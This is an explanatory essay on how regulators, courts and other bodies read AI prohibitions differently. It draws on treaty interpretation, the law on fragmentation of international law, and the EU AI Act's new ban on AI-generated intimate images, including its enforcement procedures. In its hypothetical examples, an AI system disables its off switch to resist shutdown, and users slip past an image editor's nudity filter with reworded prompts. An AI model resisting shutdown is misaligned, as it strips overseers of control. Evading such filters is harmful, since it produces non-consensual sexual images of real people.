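# When Several Bodies Interpret the Same AI Red Line Differently

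## What a red line is, who reads it, and what fragmentation means

An AI red line prohibits certain behavior by an AI system, or certain uses of one, without exceptions and regardless of the benefits. Ordinary regulation might let a company release a risky model once it has reduced the risk enough, but a red line would forbid the release whatever the company offered in return. The phrase comes from diplomacy. Campaigners used it in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 statement that asked governments to agree on verifiable international prohibitions by the end of 2026.

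When a case comes up, more than one body can usually decide what such a prohibition means. A regulator reads the ban to enforce it. A court reads it when a company challenges the regulator or a victim sues. A safety institute, which is a government body that tests advanced AI models, reads it when choosing which test to run and what result would count as a breach. If the ban is in a treaty, a committee that monitors the treaty may read it too, and every government that joined will have a view on whether its own companies and those of its rivals comply. Each of these is an interpreting body, meaning one that decides what the prohibition means in practice. The company under the ban normally reads it before any of them, but its reading lasts only until one of them disagrees. The European Union's new ban on AI-generated intimate images will have several of these kinds of reader.

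### The AI bans that exist

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent count of the prohibitions there are to interpret. It covers rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, in the laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills of 19 countries and the EU as of 30 July 2026. Of the 127 prohibitions it lists, 90 forbid a use, such as scraping facial images or identifying people remotely by their bodies in real time, 13 forbid an outcome, and only 24 forbid a capability, meaning something a system can do regardless of how anyone uses it.

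The small number of capability bans matters because evaluators can test for a capability before a model goes on sale, but they can detect a forbidden use only after it happens. About half of the use bans are legally binding, compared with a fifth of the capability bans, or roughly five across all twenty jurisdictions. Of the 24 capability bans, ten come from the United Arab Emirates, six from Australia and three from India. Only one prohibition concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking, although these dangers dominate the international debate.

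Schwab and colleagues class 39 of the 127 as absolute, and only these are red lines in the strict sense. The rest apply only under certain conditions, or restrict an activity without banning it. Twenty-seven of the 39 have no mechanism for detecting a breach, because absolute bans tend to appear in criminal codes and ethics charters, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing.

The count's gaps probably affect the result. It leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, and it leaves out defence and national security, where a government might well keep its rules on weapons. It also leaves out court rulings, so it covers what the texts contain but not how anyone has interpreted them.

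### Three disagreements that look alike

When one authority allows an AI system and another forbids it, the disagreement can be any of three kinds. They look the same from outside but need different remedies.

The two authorities may be applying different texts. Schwab and colleagues give a real example in the rules on loss of control, the danger that people can no longer correct or stop a system. Emirati ethics instruments rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. The Australian state of New South Wales limits self-replication and asks for kill switches that work in real time. Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a commitment not to proceed. No two of these share a threshold or a trigger. A system could satisfy one and fail another even if everyone read the rules correctly, and only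 the people who write the rules can remove the difference.

The authorities may instead read the same text differently. Suppose a rule bans the deployment of any AI system that resists shutdown. One country's regulator thinks "resists" covers any system that keeps running after an operator tells it to stop, even because of a software fault. Another country's regulator thinks it covers only systems that act to stay on, for instance by disabling the off switch. A model with a faulty stop command is then illegal in the first country and legal in the second, even though the wording is identical. Redrafting the rule helps up to a point, but the new wording also has to be interpreted. Otherwise, the authorities need to give one of them the final say, consult each other, or regularly follow each other's readings. Such differences in interpretation are called divergent readings here, and they are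 the main subject of what follows.

Finally, the authorities may agree on what the red line means but test for violations differently. For example, both regulators might accept the narrow reading and test the same model. One sees it sabotage the off switch in three trials out of a thousand, while the other, using different prompts, sees no sabotage. Shared tests might settle this kind of disagreement, which legal argument cannot do.

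In practice, reading a red line and measuring against it are harder to separate than this. Schwab and colleagues found that none of the 127 prohibitions sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. So a tester who has to decide how many failures in a thousand amount to "resisting" is interpreting the ban, even if the decision looks technical. That job often falls to bodies with little authority to enforce their interpretation. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study that have an institution for evaluating AI, only the EU has one that can act on what it finds, the AI Office.

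### The Vienna Convention's rules of interpretation

When the text is a treaty, its readers at least share a method. Articles 31 to 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out rules for interpreting treaties. International courts regard these articles as customary law, so they also apply to states that never joined the Convention, such as the United States.

Imagine that the shutdown rule stood in a treaty. Under Article 31(1), an interpreter reads in good faith and looks for the ordinary meaning of "resists", in its context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context, under Article 31(2), includes the rest of the text with its preamble and annexes, together with certain agreements and instruments that the parties made when they concluded the treaty. Article 31(3) then adds three things that an interpreter has to take into account:

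- (a) Any later agreement between the parties about what the treaty means or how to apply it. If all the parties declared that a faulty stop command does not count as resistance, that would weigh very heavily.
- (b) Later practice in applying the treaty, provided it establishes that the parties agree on the meaning. If every party had for years licensed models with faulty stop commands and nobody had objected, an interpreter could infer an agreement nobody wrote down.
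- (c) Any other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. A ban on AI in weapons systems, say, would have to be read with the law of armed conflict in view.

Article 32 lets an interpreter use the negotiating records and the circumstances in which states concluded the treaty as a supplement, either to confirm a meaning or to find one when Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. Under Article 33, if a treaty has several official languages, each version has equal authority unless the parties agreed otherwise. If the Chinese and English words differ in a way the other rules cannot resolve, the interpreter adopts the meaning that best reconciles them.

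These rules structure an argument but do not settle it. The ordinary meaning of "resists" suggests some opposition, which favours the narrow reading, while the purpose, presumably keeping humans in control, favours the broad one. Article 31 does not set their relative weight. Paragraphs (a) and (b) could settle the matter, but both depend on the parties agreeing, which they have not done in a live dispute. None of the three articles specifies who decides.

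They also govern only treaties, so an AI ban in a national statute falls under that country's own canons of interpretation. Most AI bans are currently outside treaties. Schwab and colleagues describe the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the only binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and they found nothing in it on loss of control or weapons of mass destruction.

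### The International Law Commission on fragmentation

Other fields faced the problem of multiple interpreters earlier. Lawyers call it fragmentation, the splitting of international law into specialised regimes, such as trade law, human rights law and the law of the sea, whose rules or interpretations may conflict. *Fragmentation of International Law* (Koskenniemi, 2006) attributes it to the lack of a world legislature. States make law in separate groups, each for its own problem and with relatively little knowledge of what the other groups are doing.

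Worry about fragmentation grew in the 1990s, when states created the World Trade Organization (WTO), a tribunal for the law of the sea and several criminal courts within a few years. In 2000 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts that studies and drafts international law, took up the topic under the title "Risks ensuing from the fragmentation of international law". In 2002 it formed a Study Group and changed "risks" to "difficulties arising from the diversification and expansion of international law", a milder title for something the members thought also had benefits. Governments seem to have found it hard to say what the danger was. According to a United Nations press summary, Germany's representative told the General Assembly's legal committee in 2006 that everyone sensed a certain uneasiness but that the precise concern was hard to identify.

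The Study Group finished its work that year with a long analytical study by its chairman, the Finnish lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, and a set of 42 short conclusions. Neither is binding. The Commission and the General Assembly both "took note" of the conclusions, according to the procedural history in the United Nations Audiovisual Library of International Law's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2012).

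Koskenniemi distinguishes three patterns of conflict. In the first, two institutions interpret the same general rule differently. The standard example is two international courts that used different tests for when a state controls an armed group abroad. In the second, a special body of law develops as an exception to the general law. In the third, two special bodies of law conflict with each other, as trade law and environmental law sometimes do.

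His main illustration shows how easily the patterns overlap. The MOX Plant, a nuclear facility at Sellafield in England, was the subject of separate proceedings under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a regional treaty on the marine environment of the North-East Atlantic, and EU law. Britain objected that the same matter was pending elsewhere. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea answered in 2001 that even identical rights in different treaties exist separately, and that different institutions might apply the same rule differently because context, purpose, later practice and negotiating history differ between treaties. This is a respectable application of the Vienna rules, but it also means that copying an AI ban word for word into several treaties would not guarantee it one meaning.

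For dealing with such conflicts the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), which contains the 42 conclusions, offers mostly old tools:

- A presumption against conflict. When several rules bear on one issue, an interpreter should, as far as possible, read them as a single set of compatible obligations.
- Special over general law. The more specific rule has priority, because it usually fits the circumstances better. The general rule stays in the background and fills gaps.
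- Later over earlier law. The newer treaty prevails where all the parties to it also belong to the older one. If the membership differs, a state may owe incompatible duties to different partners and have to answer for breaking one of them.
- Hierarchy. A few norms, such as the prohibition of genocide, override any treaty (lawyers call them *jus cogens*), and obligations under the United Nations Charter prevail over other agreements.
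- Systemic integration. Under Article 31(3)(c) of the Vienna Convention, an interpreter reads a treaty as part of international law as a whole, with the other rules that bind the parties in view.

The middle three tools choose between two rules, so they are of little use when two readers interpret the same rule differently. Preferring the more specific treaty, for example, doesn't help to choose between two readings of "resists shutdown" in a single rule. The presumption against conflict also requires more than one rule. Systemic integration can apply to a single text because it widens what each reader has to consider, and it may well bring their readings closer. But two readers can both apply it conscientiously and still disagree.

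This has already happened with Article 31(3)(c) itself. In a dispute over genetically modified crops, the EU asked a WTO panel to take account of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on biosafety. The panel refused in 2006 because some WTO members, including the three complainants (the United States, Canada and Argentina), had not ratified the Protocol. It took "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) to mean all the parties to the treaty being interpreted. Koskenniemi's study rejected that view. *ILC Report on "Fragmentation" is Out and Favors Close WTO-International Law Link* (2006), a post on a trade-law blog, called this critique remarkable because the panel's report was then still interim and supposedly confidential. The post added that the Commission's shorter conclusions were more ambiguous on the point. So the provision that should make interpreters converge now had divergent readings, and no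 body had the authority to choose between them for everyone.

The International Law Commission left this out deliberately. It recognised at the outset that fragmentation raised an institutional problem, about which bodies have jurisdiction and how they rank, as well as the substantive problem of clashing rules. It set the institutional problem aside as "best dealt with by the institutions themselves". The first 29 conclusions come closest to addressing it in their advice on disputes over conflicting treaties. Under that advice, the parties should first negotiate. If that fails and the conflict lies within one regime, they should use that regime's own procedure. If the conflict crosses regimes, special care should be taken to ensure that whoever settles it is independent. The Commission thus offers guidance on how to interpret rules but leaves open whose interpretation prevails.

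### Peters's reply: the courts have learned to coordinate

A decade later, Anne Peters, a director of the Max Planck Institute for international law in Heidelberg, argued in *The refinement of international law* (2017) that the institutions had dealt with fragmentation and that it was time to "bury the f-word". She thinks the fear of the early 2000s has not come true, because judges have developed techniques for fitting the regimes together.

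Her evidence comes mainly from judgments. In *Al-Jedda* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights presumed that the United Nations Security Council does not intend to make states violate human rights, and held that courts must interpret an ambiguous resolution in the way most consistent with the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Hassan* (2014), the same court considered a wartime detention that met none of the Convention's grounds for imprisonment. It read the Convention together with the law of armed conflict, which allows such detention, and found no conflict between them. Courts also cite each other more often. Peters reports that the prevailing reading of "the parties" in Article 31(3)(c) has moved away from the WTO panel's. Under the prevailing view, the other treaty need only bind the states in the dispute, and the WTO's own Appellate Body moved toward that view in 2011.

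She also points out that even if states put all their law into one treaty, the bodies applying it would still have to rank its aims against each other in concrete cases, and they could rank them differently. Better drafting alone may therefore not prevent fragmentation.

The reply shows that divergence between courts is less common and less persistent than the alarm of 2001 suggested, but the coordination Peters describes is voluntary. She quotes Christopher Greenwood, then a judge at the International Court of Justice, who wrote in 2012 that each international court should draw on the others' case law but need not reach the same conclusions. By her account, a proposal to let other tribunals refer questions to the International Court of Justice, which would have created something like a central reader, had no political chance of being adopted. Harmonising can also be one-sided. In *Al-Jedda*,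 the European court read the Security Council's text to fit the treaty it was itself responsible for, relying on a presumed intention that Peters considers closer to a legal fiction. A second court, trying just as sincerely to harmonise the same resolution with a different treaty, could have read it differently.

Judges publish reasons that other judges can cite. But a safety institute that tests a model under a voluntary agreement, or a ministry that privately decides a rival state has crossed a line, may never explain how it interpreted the ban, leaving later interpreters no reasoning to follow or dispute.

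## The EU ban on AI-generated intimate images: one text, many authorities

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and those that make child sexual abuse material. The ban is in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, under Article 5, which lists the practices the EU forbids outright. The wording is the same in all 27 member states, but each has its own authorities to apply it, and several EU bodies will interpret it too.

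### How Grok led to the ban

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is also built into his social network X. In late December 2025 it gained a picture-editing feature, and users began creating sexualised images of real women and girls and sharing them on X (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU moves to regulate AI nudification but key challenges remain*). The Paris nonprofit AI Forensics estimated that people made at least 6,700 sexual images with the tool on 5 and 6 January alone, according to Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026).

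Seck and Maier report that authorities began investigating X almost immediately under two existing laws, the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to deal with illegal content, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. Even before the ban, different authorities were judging the same images under different rules. Campaigners and governments now wanted to keep tools off the market because of the images people could make with them, which neither law does directly.

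Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* that by early February, Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among the governments backing a ban in the AI Act. He noted that legal constraints might limit what new prohibitions could be added to the amendments then under negotiation, which mostly simplified or postponed other parts of the Act. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May (Euronews, 2026). The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July and does include the ban. It entered into force on 27 July and gave companies until December to comply with the ban.

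### What the ban covers

The ban consists of two new points in Article 5(1). Point (ba) forbids selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activities. It applies unless the person gives "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular generation or manipulation. Point (bb) applies the same ban to child sexual abuse material, as defined in an earlier EU directive. Consent is irrelevant under this point, but there is an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law.

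Paragraph 1a narrows both points considerably. It forbids a company to put a system on the market in two situations. In the first, the system is intended to make the forbidden material, as with "nudification" apps advertised as able to undress anyone in a photograph. In the second, the system has a different purpose, but the forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct misuse.

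The ban is a red line in the strict sense for an app made to undress people without their consent, but it is closer to ordinary safety regulation for a general image generator, because compliance depends on the quality of the safeguards. Some campaigners had wanted this. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued in April that the ban should exempt providers who take adequate precautions and act on misuse, partly out of concern for open-source developers. A ban on any system capable of producing such images would have been much easier to interpret, but it would also have outlawed a large share of ordinary image generators.

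The rule is simpler for deployers, the Act's term for those who use an AI system other than for purely personal purposes. They break the ban only if they use the system in order to make the forbidden material. A schoolboy who uses AI at home to undress a classmate in a photo is therefore subject to criminal law, not the AI Act.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A nudification start-up with a turnover of €2 million would therefore face a fine of at most €140,000.

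### The words that authorities could read differently

The European Parliament and Council tried to limit disagreement by explaining the ban in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede an EU law's articles. Recitals help interpreters, but they have no binding force of their own and cannot override an article. The recitals on this ban also raise new questions in several places.

Authorities could disagree about what counts as "realistic". Recital 12 ties the term to showing a person's "face, voice or their body" in a credible, real-life manner, and excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. If an image put a photographic face on a naked cartoon body, one authority could decide that the credible face is enough, since the recital's list uses "or". Another could decide that the cartoonish body puts the image outside the ban.

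The new text does not explain what "identifiable" means. A picture may hide a woman's face but show a tattoo that her colleagues would recognise and a stranger would not. Data protection law counts people as identifiable even if they can be identified only indirectly, so an authority that borrows its definition would probably apply the ban to this picture. An authority that asks whether an ordinary viewer could name the woman would not apply it.

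Consent looks more clearly defined, with five adjectives attached to it. SMARTmania's *Přísný zákaz AI porna. Evropská unie tvrdě zaklekla na „svlékací aplikace“* (2026) reports that the Czech telecommunications office, one of the country's supervisors under the AI Act, has already said publicly that it reads them to mean general consent to the use of a photo is not enough. What counts as proof of consent is harder to settle. Under recital 12, a system intended for intimate images of real people must include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent, but one authority may accept a ticked box while another insists on checking the person's identity. An interviewee in Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear* argued that whoever creates or shares an image should have to prove consent, so that victims don't have to prove its absence.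 The prohibition itself does not assign the burden of proof.

A medical exception also appears only in the recital, not in point (ba). According to the recital, the ban does not prevent doctors from using such systems to diagnose or treat a patient who cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. An authority that takes the article literally would have to find another reason to allow this use.

The phrase that matters most for large developers is "reasonable and adequate". The recital lists possible safeguards, including cleaned training data, training the model to refuse, filters on requests and outputs, and ways to report abuse. Under the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article sets a different standard, which is that safeguards "reliably prevent" the material. A filter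 that stops 98% of attempts certainly reduces the likelihood, but it is debatable whether it meets the article's standard.

Point (bb) itself allows the rule to vary between countries, because national law decides when the "without right" defence applies. Recital 13 mentions police work and testers who check whether a system complies with the ban. The same safety test could be lawful in a country whose law clearly protects such testers and legally risky in one whose law does not.

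### One photo editor judged twice

Suppose a small company sells a photo editor built on an image model another firm released. Its filter blocks requests to undress people, but users sometimes get past it with roundabout wording. When testers try 1,000 such requests, 20 produce a realistic nude of the person in the photo. The company blocks each wording within a week of a report, and users then find new ones.

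A strict authority would reason that the company did not intend its editor for nudes, so the case depends on its safeguards. The outcome is foreseeable, because users keep producing it, and reproducible, because anyone who types the same words gets a similar picture without modifying the software. Under the recital, a provider has to plan for foreseeable circumvention. The safeguards also fall short of the state of the art, because competing editors scan the finished picture before showing it and this one does not. The authority would conclude that twenty successes in a thousand attempts is not reliable prevention and that the company has to take the editor off the market.

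A lenient authority could accept all of these facts and clear the company. It could find that the outcome is not reproducible in any lasting sense, because each workaround stops working within a week, and that the filter sufficiently reduces the likelihood, because it stops 98% of deliberate attempts. The safeguards must be reasonable for the specific system, and a scanner that slows every edit may be too much to ask of a small firm. The company also corrects reported misuse, as paragraph 1a requires, and the authority could conclude that the users are the real offenders.

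Both authorities can cite official text for every step. The strict one has the better argument on "reliably prevent", since that phrase is in the article, but the other has the better argument on what is reasonable for a small company. The figure of 20 is uncertain, since testers using other prompts might have found 200 or none.

### Who reads the ban

At least five kinds of body will have to decide what these words mean:

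- National market surveillance authorities, the offices that check whether products on a country's market comply with EU law. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* calls them the primary enforcers. The photo editor above would fall to them in every country where the company sells it.
- The AI Office, a part of the European Commission. It has exclusive authority over providers in two situations: when the same company or group develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, and when the system forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. There are exceptions, for example for law enforcement.
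- Data protection authorities. They apply the GDPR rather than Article 5, but a photo of an identifiable person is personal data, so they will often rule on identifiability and consent in the same cases. Sixty-one authorities from around the world have already issued a joint statement on AI-generated intimate images, as Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* reports.
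- National courts. They hear challenges to national authorities' decisions, and according to The Brussels Times (2026), people and organisations can also ask them to enforce the ban directly. A victim could therefore get a court's reading before any regulator has acted.
- The Commission as enforcer of the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. It needs a view on which apps are illegal before it can judge whether an app store does enough to keep them out.

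The AI Office's share is larger than it may look, because the big developers tend to build their products on their own models. Grok would probably qualify on both grounds. This removes much of the risk that the 27 member states will reach different answers about the best-known systems. Some risk remains because the office's exclusive authority covers deployers only if they belong to the provider's group. If an advertising agency used Grok to make a forbidden image, a national authority would judge the agency while the AI Office judged xAI, and the two might disagree about whether the image was realistic or the woman in it identifiable.

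On the ban's first day, the Commission used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to send requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about the possible availability of nudification apps on their services. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission asked what the companies had done to stop such content from spreading, whether they had assessed risks such as fuelling gender-based violence, and how they kept users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. Such a request can lead to an investigation and fines, but the Commission stressed that it is not a finding of infringement, according to Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos*.

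This was a sensible place to start, because a few app stores and search engines lead users to many small apps whose makers may be hard to find. Starting there also means platform regulators may form a working interpretation of the ban before the authorities in charge of it do. Recital 32 lets the Commission's platform enforcers ask the AI Office whether an Article 5 prohibition applies, but does not require them to. Information obtained under one law can be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees, so the two sides could judge the same app on different evidence.

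### Guidelines, the Board and requests to the AI Office

Recital 4 asks the Commission and national authorities to avoid "inconsistent interpretations or divergent enforcement", and the Act gives them several ways to do so.

The broadest is guidance from the Commission. It already has guidelines on the older Article 5 prohibitions, and on 2 December it published a draft on the new ban, open for comments until 8 January 2027. The Commission describes the existing guidelines as non-binding and reserves authoritative interpretation for the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. National authorities may therefore depart from the guidelines, but they cannot ignore them, because under the amended Article 99, member states must take them into account when they enforce penalties. Good examples in the guidelines would probably settle many of the easier disputes. If the Commission wrote in the guidelines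 that an image editor must scan its finished pictures, the lenient authority in the example would find its position much harder to defend.

The European Artificial Intelligence Board has one representative from each member state. The Commission must involve it in writing the guidelines, and national authorities can use it to compare cases and agree on a common interpretation. The Board can give advice and recommendations, but it cannot overrule an authority that interprets the ban differently.

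A national authority that suspects a breach involving a system under the AI Office can send the Office a reasoned request to investigate. The AI Office has to take "utmost account" of the request and reply within four months, either announcing that it will use its powers or giving its reasons for declining. It also has to notify the national authority before it restricts a system on that country's market.

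The AI Office may also end an investigation without interpreting the ban. If a company offers commitments that would ensure compliance, the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. If xAI promised to add a better filter, for example, users would be safer, but nobody would have decided whether the old filter was "reasonable and adequate". A national authority with a similar case would have only the promised filter as guidance.

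### Objecting to another country's measure

The strongest tool for national disputes is in Articles 79 and 81 of the Act. (Article 80, which lies between them, concerns companies that wrongly classify their systems as not high-risk.) The copy of the amending law in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to any of the three, so the original procedure and its shorter deadlines for Article 5 cases still apply. If the strict authority acted against the photo editor, the case would run like this:

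1. The authority evaluates the editor, finds a breach, and orders the company to fix or withdraw it within 15 working days at most. If it thinks the breach extends beyond its own country, it informs the Commission and the other member states.
2. If the company does not comply, the authority provisionally restricts or bans the editor on its own market. It notifies the Commission and the other states, and says whether the reason is a breach of Article 5.
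3. The other authorities and the Commission have 30 days to object. For most other breaches they would have three months. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other authorities have to make sure that appropriate restrictions apply on their markets too.
4. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the authority and the company and decides whether the measure is justified. It has 60 days from the notification, compared with six months in most other cases.
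5. If the Commission upholds the measure, every member state has to restrict the editor. If it rejects the measure, the first state has to withdraw it.

If the notification came on 1 March, objections would be due by 31 March and the Commission's decision by 30 April. This is very fast for a dispute between governments, and it produces one answer for the whole EU market. The procedure also gives the guidelines more weight than their non-binding status suggests, because the Commission both writes them and decides the objections. An authority that departs from them would probably lose at step 4, unless it could persuade the Commission to change its mind or a court to disagree with the Commission.

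However, the procedure favours strictness because it begins only when an authority restricts a system. If the lenient authority reviews the editor and does nothing, there is no measure to object to, and the editor stays on sale there until a stricter authority elsewhere acts. That authority's restriction then stands unless someone objects within 30 days, so an understaffed office that misses the deadline must enforce an interpretation it may never have considered. This bias may be justified for images that do lasting harm within hours, but it could also let a single cautious authority force a useful product off the whole EU market if nobody else paid attention.

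The procedure does not cover fines. Two authorities could agree that the company must withdraw the editor, and then one could fine it heavily and the other not at all. The procedure also does not cover private lawsuits or data protection authorities, whose disagreements go to a separate board. If a court in one country orders the company to pay a victim and a court in another dismisses an identical claim, the Commission cannot overrule either court.

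None of these authorities appears to have issued a decision on Article 5 yet, though the evidence is thin. Reports by The Brussels Times and TechCentral.ie from the new ban's first day mention no decisions on it or on the older prohibitions, which have applied since 2 February 2025. The press could easily have missed a small national case. Decisions by the AI Office will be easier to find, because it has to publish the main content of its findings of non-compliance and of the commitments it makes binding.

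## How the EU settles it: the WhatsApp fine and references to the Court of Justice

The EU has long settled disagreements between authorities in fields other than AI. In data protection, a board of national regulators can overrule the regulator in charge of a case. In every field of EU law, a national court can pause a case and ask the Court of Justice what a rule means.

### A lead regulator and a board that can overrule it

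The GDPR applies throughout the EU, and each member state has its own authority that enforces it. If a company handles personal data across borders, the authority where it has its main EU office usually leads the case. According to National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026), the lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can make "relevant and reasoned objections". If the authorities cannot agree, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which includes the heads of the national authorities. The board needs a two-thirds majority, or a simple majority if the first vote fails. Its decision binds the authorities, and the lead authority has a month to issue a final decision that follows it.

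Ireland leads many of the biggest cases because American technology companies tend to have their European headquarters in Dublin. In December 2018 its Data Protection Commission began investigating whether WhatsApp explained clearly enough what it did with people's data. Two years later the Commission sent the other authorities a draft decision that found several breaches and proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million.

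Eight authorities objected. Some thought the fine was too low, but there were also objections to the Irish reading of the law. One of these resembles the question of who is "identifiable" in an AI-generated picture. WhatsApp users could let the app read their phone's address book, including the numbers of people who don't use WhatsApp. The app converted each of those people's numbers into a code and deleted the number. Since several numbers could produce the same code, the Irish authority concluded in its draft that the codes were not personal data. The objectors pointed out that WhatsApp stored each code alongside the users who had that person in their contacts, which could help single the person out.

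The Irish authority referred the dispute to the board in June 2021, and the board adopted Binding Decision 1/2021 at the end of July. It classified the codes as personal data, found further breaches, cut WhatsApp's deadline to comply from six months to three, and ordered the Irish authority to raise the fine. The board left the amount to the Irish authority but corrected its method, for example by requiring it to count the turnover of the whole Facebook group. The final decision imposed fines totalling €225 million, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR* (2026), a press release on the later court case. That was four and a half times the top of the original range.

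Unlike the AI Act's objection procedure, this procedure can correct a lenient reading as well as a strict one, because the lead authority has to show the others its draft even when it plans to treat the company leniently. But it requires a draft, so the others have little to object to if the lead authority never finishes its investigation. They can also use an emergency procedure. In 2023 Norway's authority, which takes part although Norway is outside the EU, temporarily banned Meta's behavioural advertising there and then asked the board for an urgent decision. The board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area within about a month.

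### Who has the last word after the WhatsApp judgment

WhatsApp sued the board in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts. The court dismissed the case in December 2022 without considering whether the board had read the GDPR correctly. It regarded the board's binding decision as an intermediate step, so WhatsApp could challenge only Ireland's final decision, in an Irish court.

WhatsApp appealed. The board argued that the Irish authority had kept some discretion in carrying out the board's instructions (Healy and Hunt, *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions*, 2026). Germany intervened on the board's side (Official Journal of the European Union, *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board*, 2026). On 10 February 2026 the Court of Justice ruled for WhatsApp. The Court held that the board's decision was open to challenge because it was the board's definitive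 position and bound the national authorities. The decision also concerned WhatsApp directly, because it changed the company's legal position and the Irish authority could not alter the result. The Court sent the case back to the General Court to decide whether WhatsApp had broken the law.

Under the old route, according to National Law Review, the Irish court alone would have decided whether to involve the Court of Justice and what to ask. A company can now put its own arguments to the EU courts, but probably with a deadline. A direct action must normally begin within two months, and since the 1994 *TWD* judgment, a company that clearly could have sued directly but didn't cannot later challenge the same decision through a national court.

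The board makes the final decision among regulators, but the General Court can annul it, and the Court of Justice can hear an appeal on points of law. Regulators can also challenge the board's decisions in court. The Irish authority did so after the board told it to investigate Meta further, and the General Court dismissed its case in January 2025.

Ireland's investigation took two years, and the regulators then needed about eight months to settle their disagreement and issue the fine. By the February judgment, the court case had lasted more than four years, all of them spent on whether WhatsApp had come to the right court. The delay matters less because suing does not automatically suspend a decision, so the board's reading applies in the meantime. But if the board had wrongly chosen the lenient reading, people would have gone without protection for just as long.

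Healy and Hunt list four more actions by Meta and WhatsApp that can now probably go ahead. One concerns a €390 million fine over Facebook and Instagram. The Irish authority's draft had accepted that Meta could justify personalised advertising by its contract with users, but the authority reversed the draft after the board disagreed, and fined Meta. Another action concerns a €1.2 billion fine and an order to stop sending personal data to the United States. Healy and Hunt also think companies may be able to challenge the board's non-binding opinions. That seems doubtful, because the Court relied heavily on Binding Decision 1/2021 having left Ireland no choice.

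### How a national court asks the Court of Justice

Most disputes about EU law reach the Court of Justice through Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, without passing through a board like this one. Article 267 lets a national court ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling on what an EU rule means or whether it is valid.

Suppose the maker of the photo editor from the previous section challenges an order to withdraw it. The judge could pause the case and ask the Court of Justice whether safeguards that fail in 2% of deliberate attempts "reliably prevent" forbidden images. The Court would explain the standard, perhaps by listing what a judge should consider. The national judge would then apply it to the filter, so even after a ruling, two national courts could reach different results on similar facts.

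Any national court may refer a question to the Court of Justice if it needs the answer to decide its case. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must refer, in principle. Any court must refer if it thinks an EU law is invalid, because the Court of Justice ruled in 1987 that only it can strike down EU law.

The Court's answer binds the national court that asked, and other national courts must follow it or refer the question again. A ruling normally applies from the date the rule took effect, because the Court sees itself as explaining what the rule always meant. If regulators had tolerated the photo editor's filter for two years and the Court then adopted a strict reading, the company would have been in breach throughout.

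### When the highest courts may decline to ask

The duty to refer has three exceptions, which come from the 1982 *CILFIT* judgment. *AG Bobek's opinion on the duty of national courts of last instance* (VATupdate, 2021) sets them out: a court of last instance need not refer if the answer could not affect the outcome, if the Court of Justice has already settled the point, or if the correct reading is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt.

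The exception for obvious answers is the one most open to abuse, because a judge who feels certain will not refer the question. In *CILFIT*, the Court tried to limit the exception by requiring judges to be convinced that the answer would be just as obvious to courts in other member states, and to bear in mind that the law's different language versions might differ. With 24 official languages, few judges probably made this comparison. In 2021 Michal Bobek, then an advocate general (an adviser who proposes an answer before the Court rules), suggested a more objective test. A court should refer a case if it raised a general question of interpretation that had more than one reasonable answer and that existing rulings did not settle.

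The Court declined to go that far in *Consorzio Italian Management* (October 2021). It kept the three exceptions but clarified how to use them. A court need not examine every language version, but it must consider any differences it knows about. It must give reasons for not referring, and be especially careful if it knows that courts in one or more member states have read the rule differently. A supreme court that knew of one judgment clearing the photo editor's filter and another condemning it could therefore hardly call the meaning of "reliably prevent" obvious.

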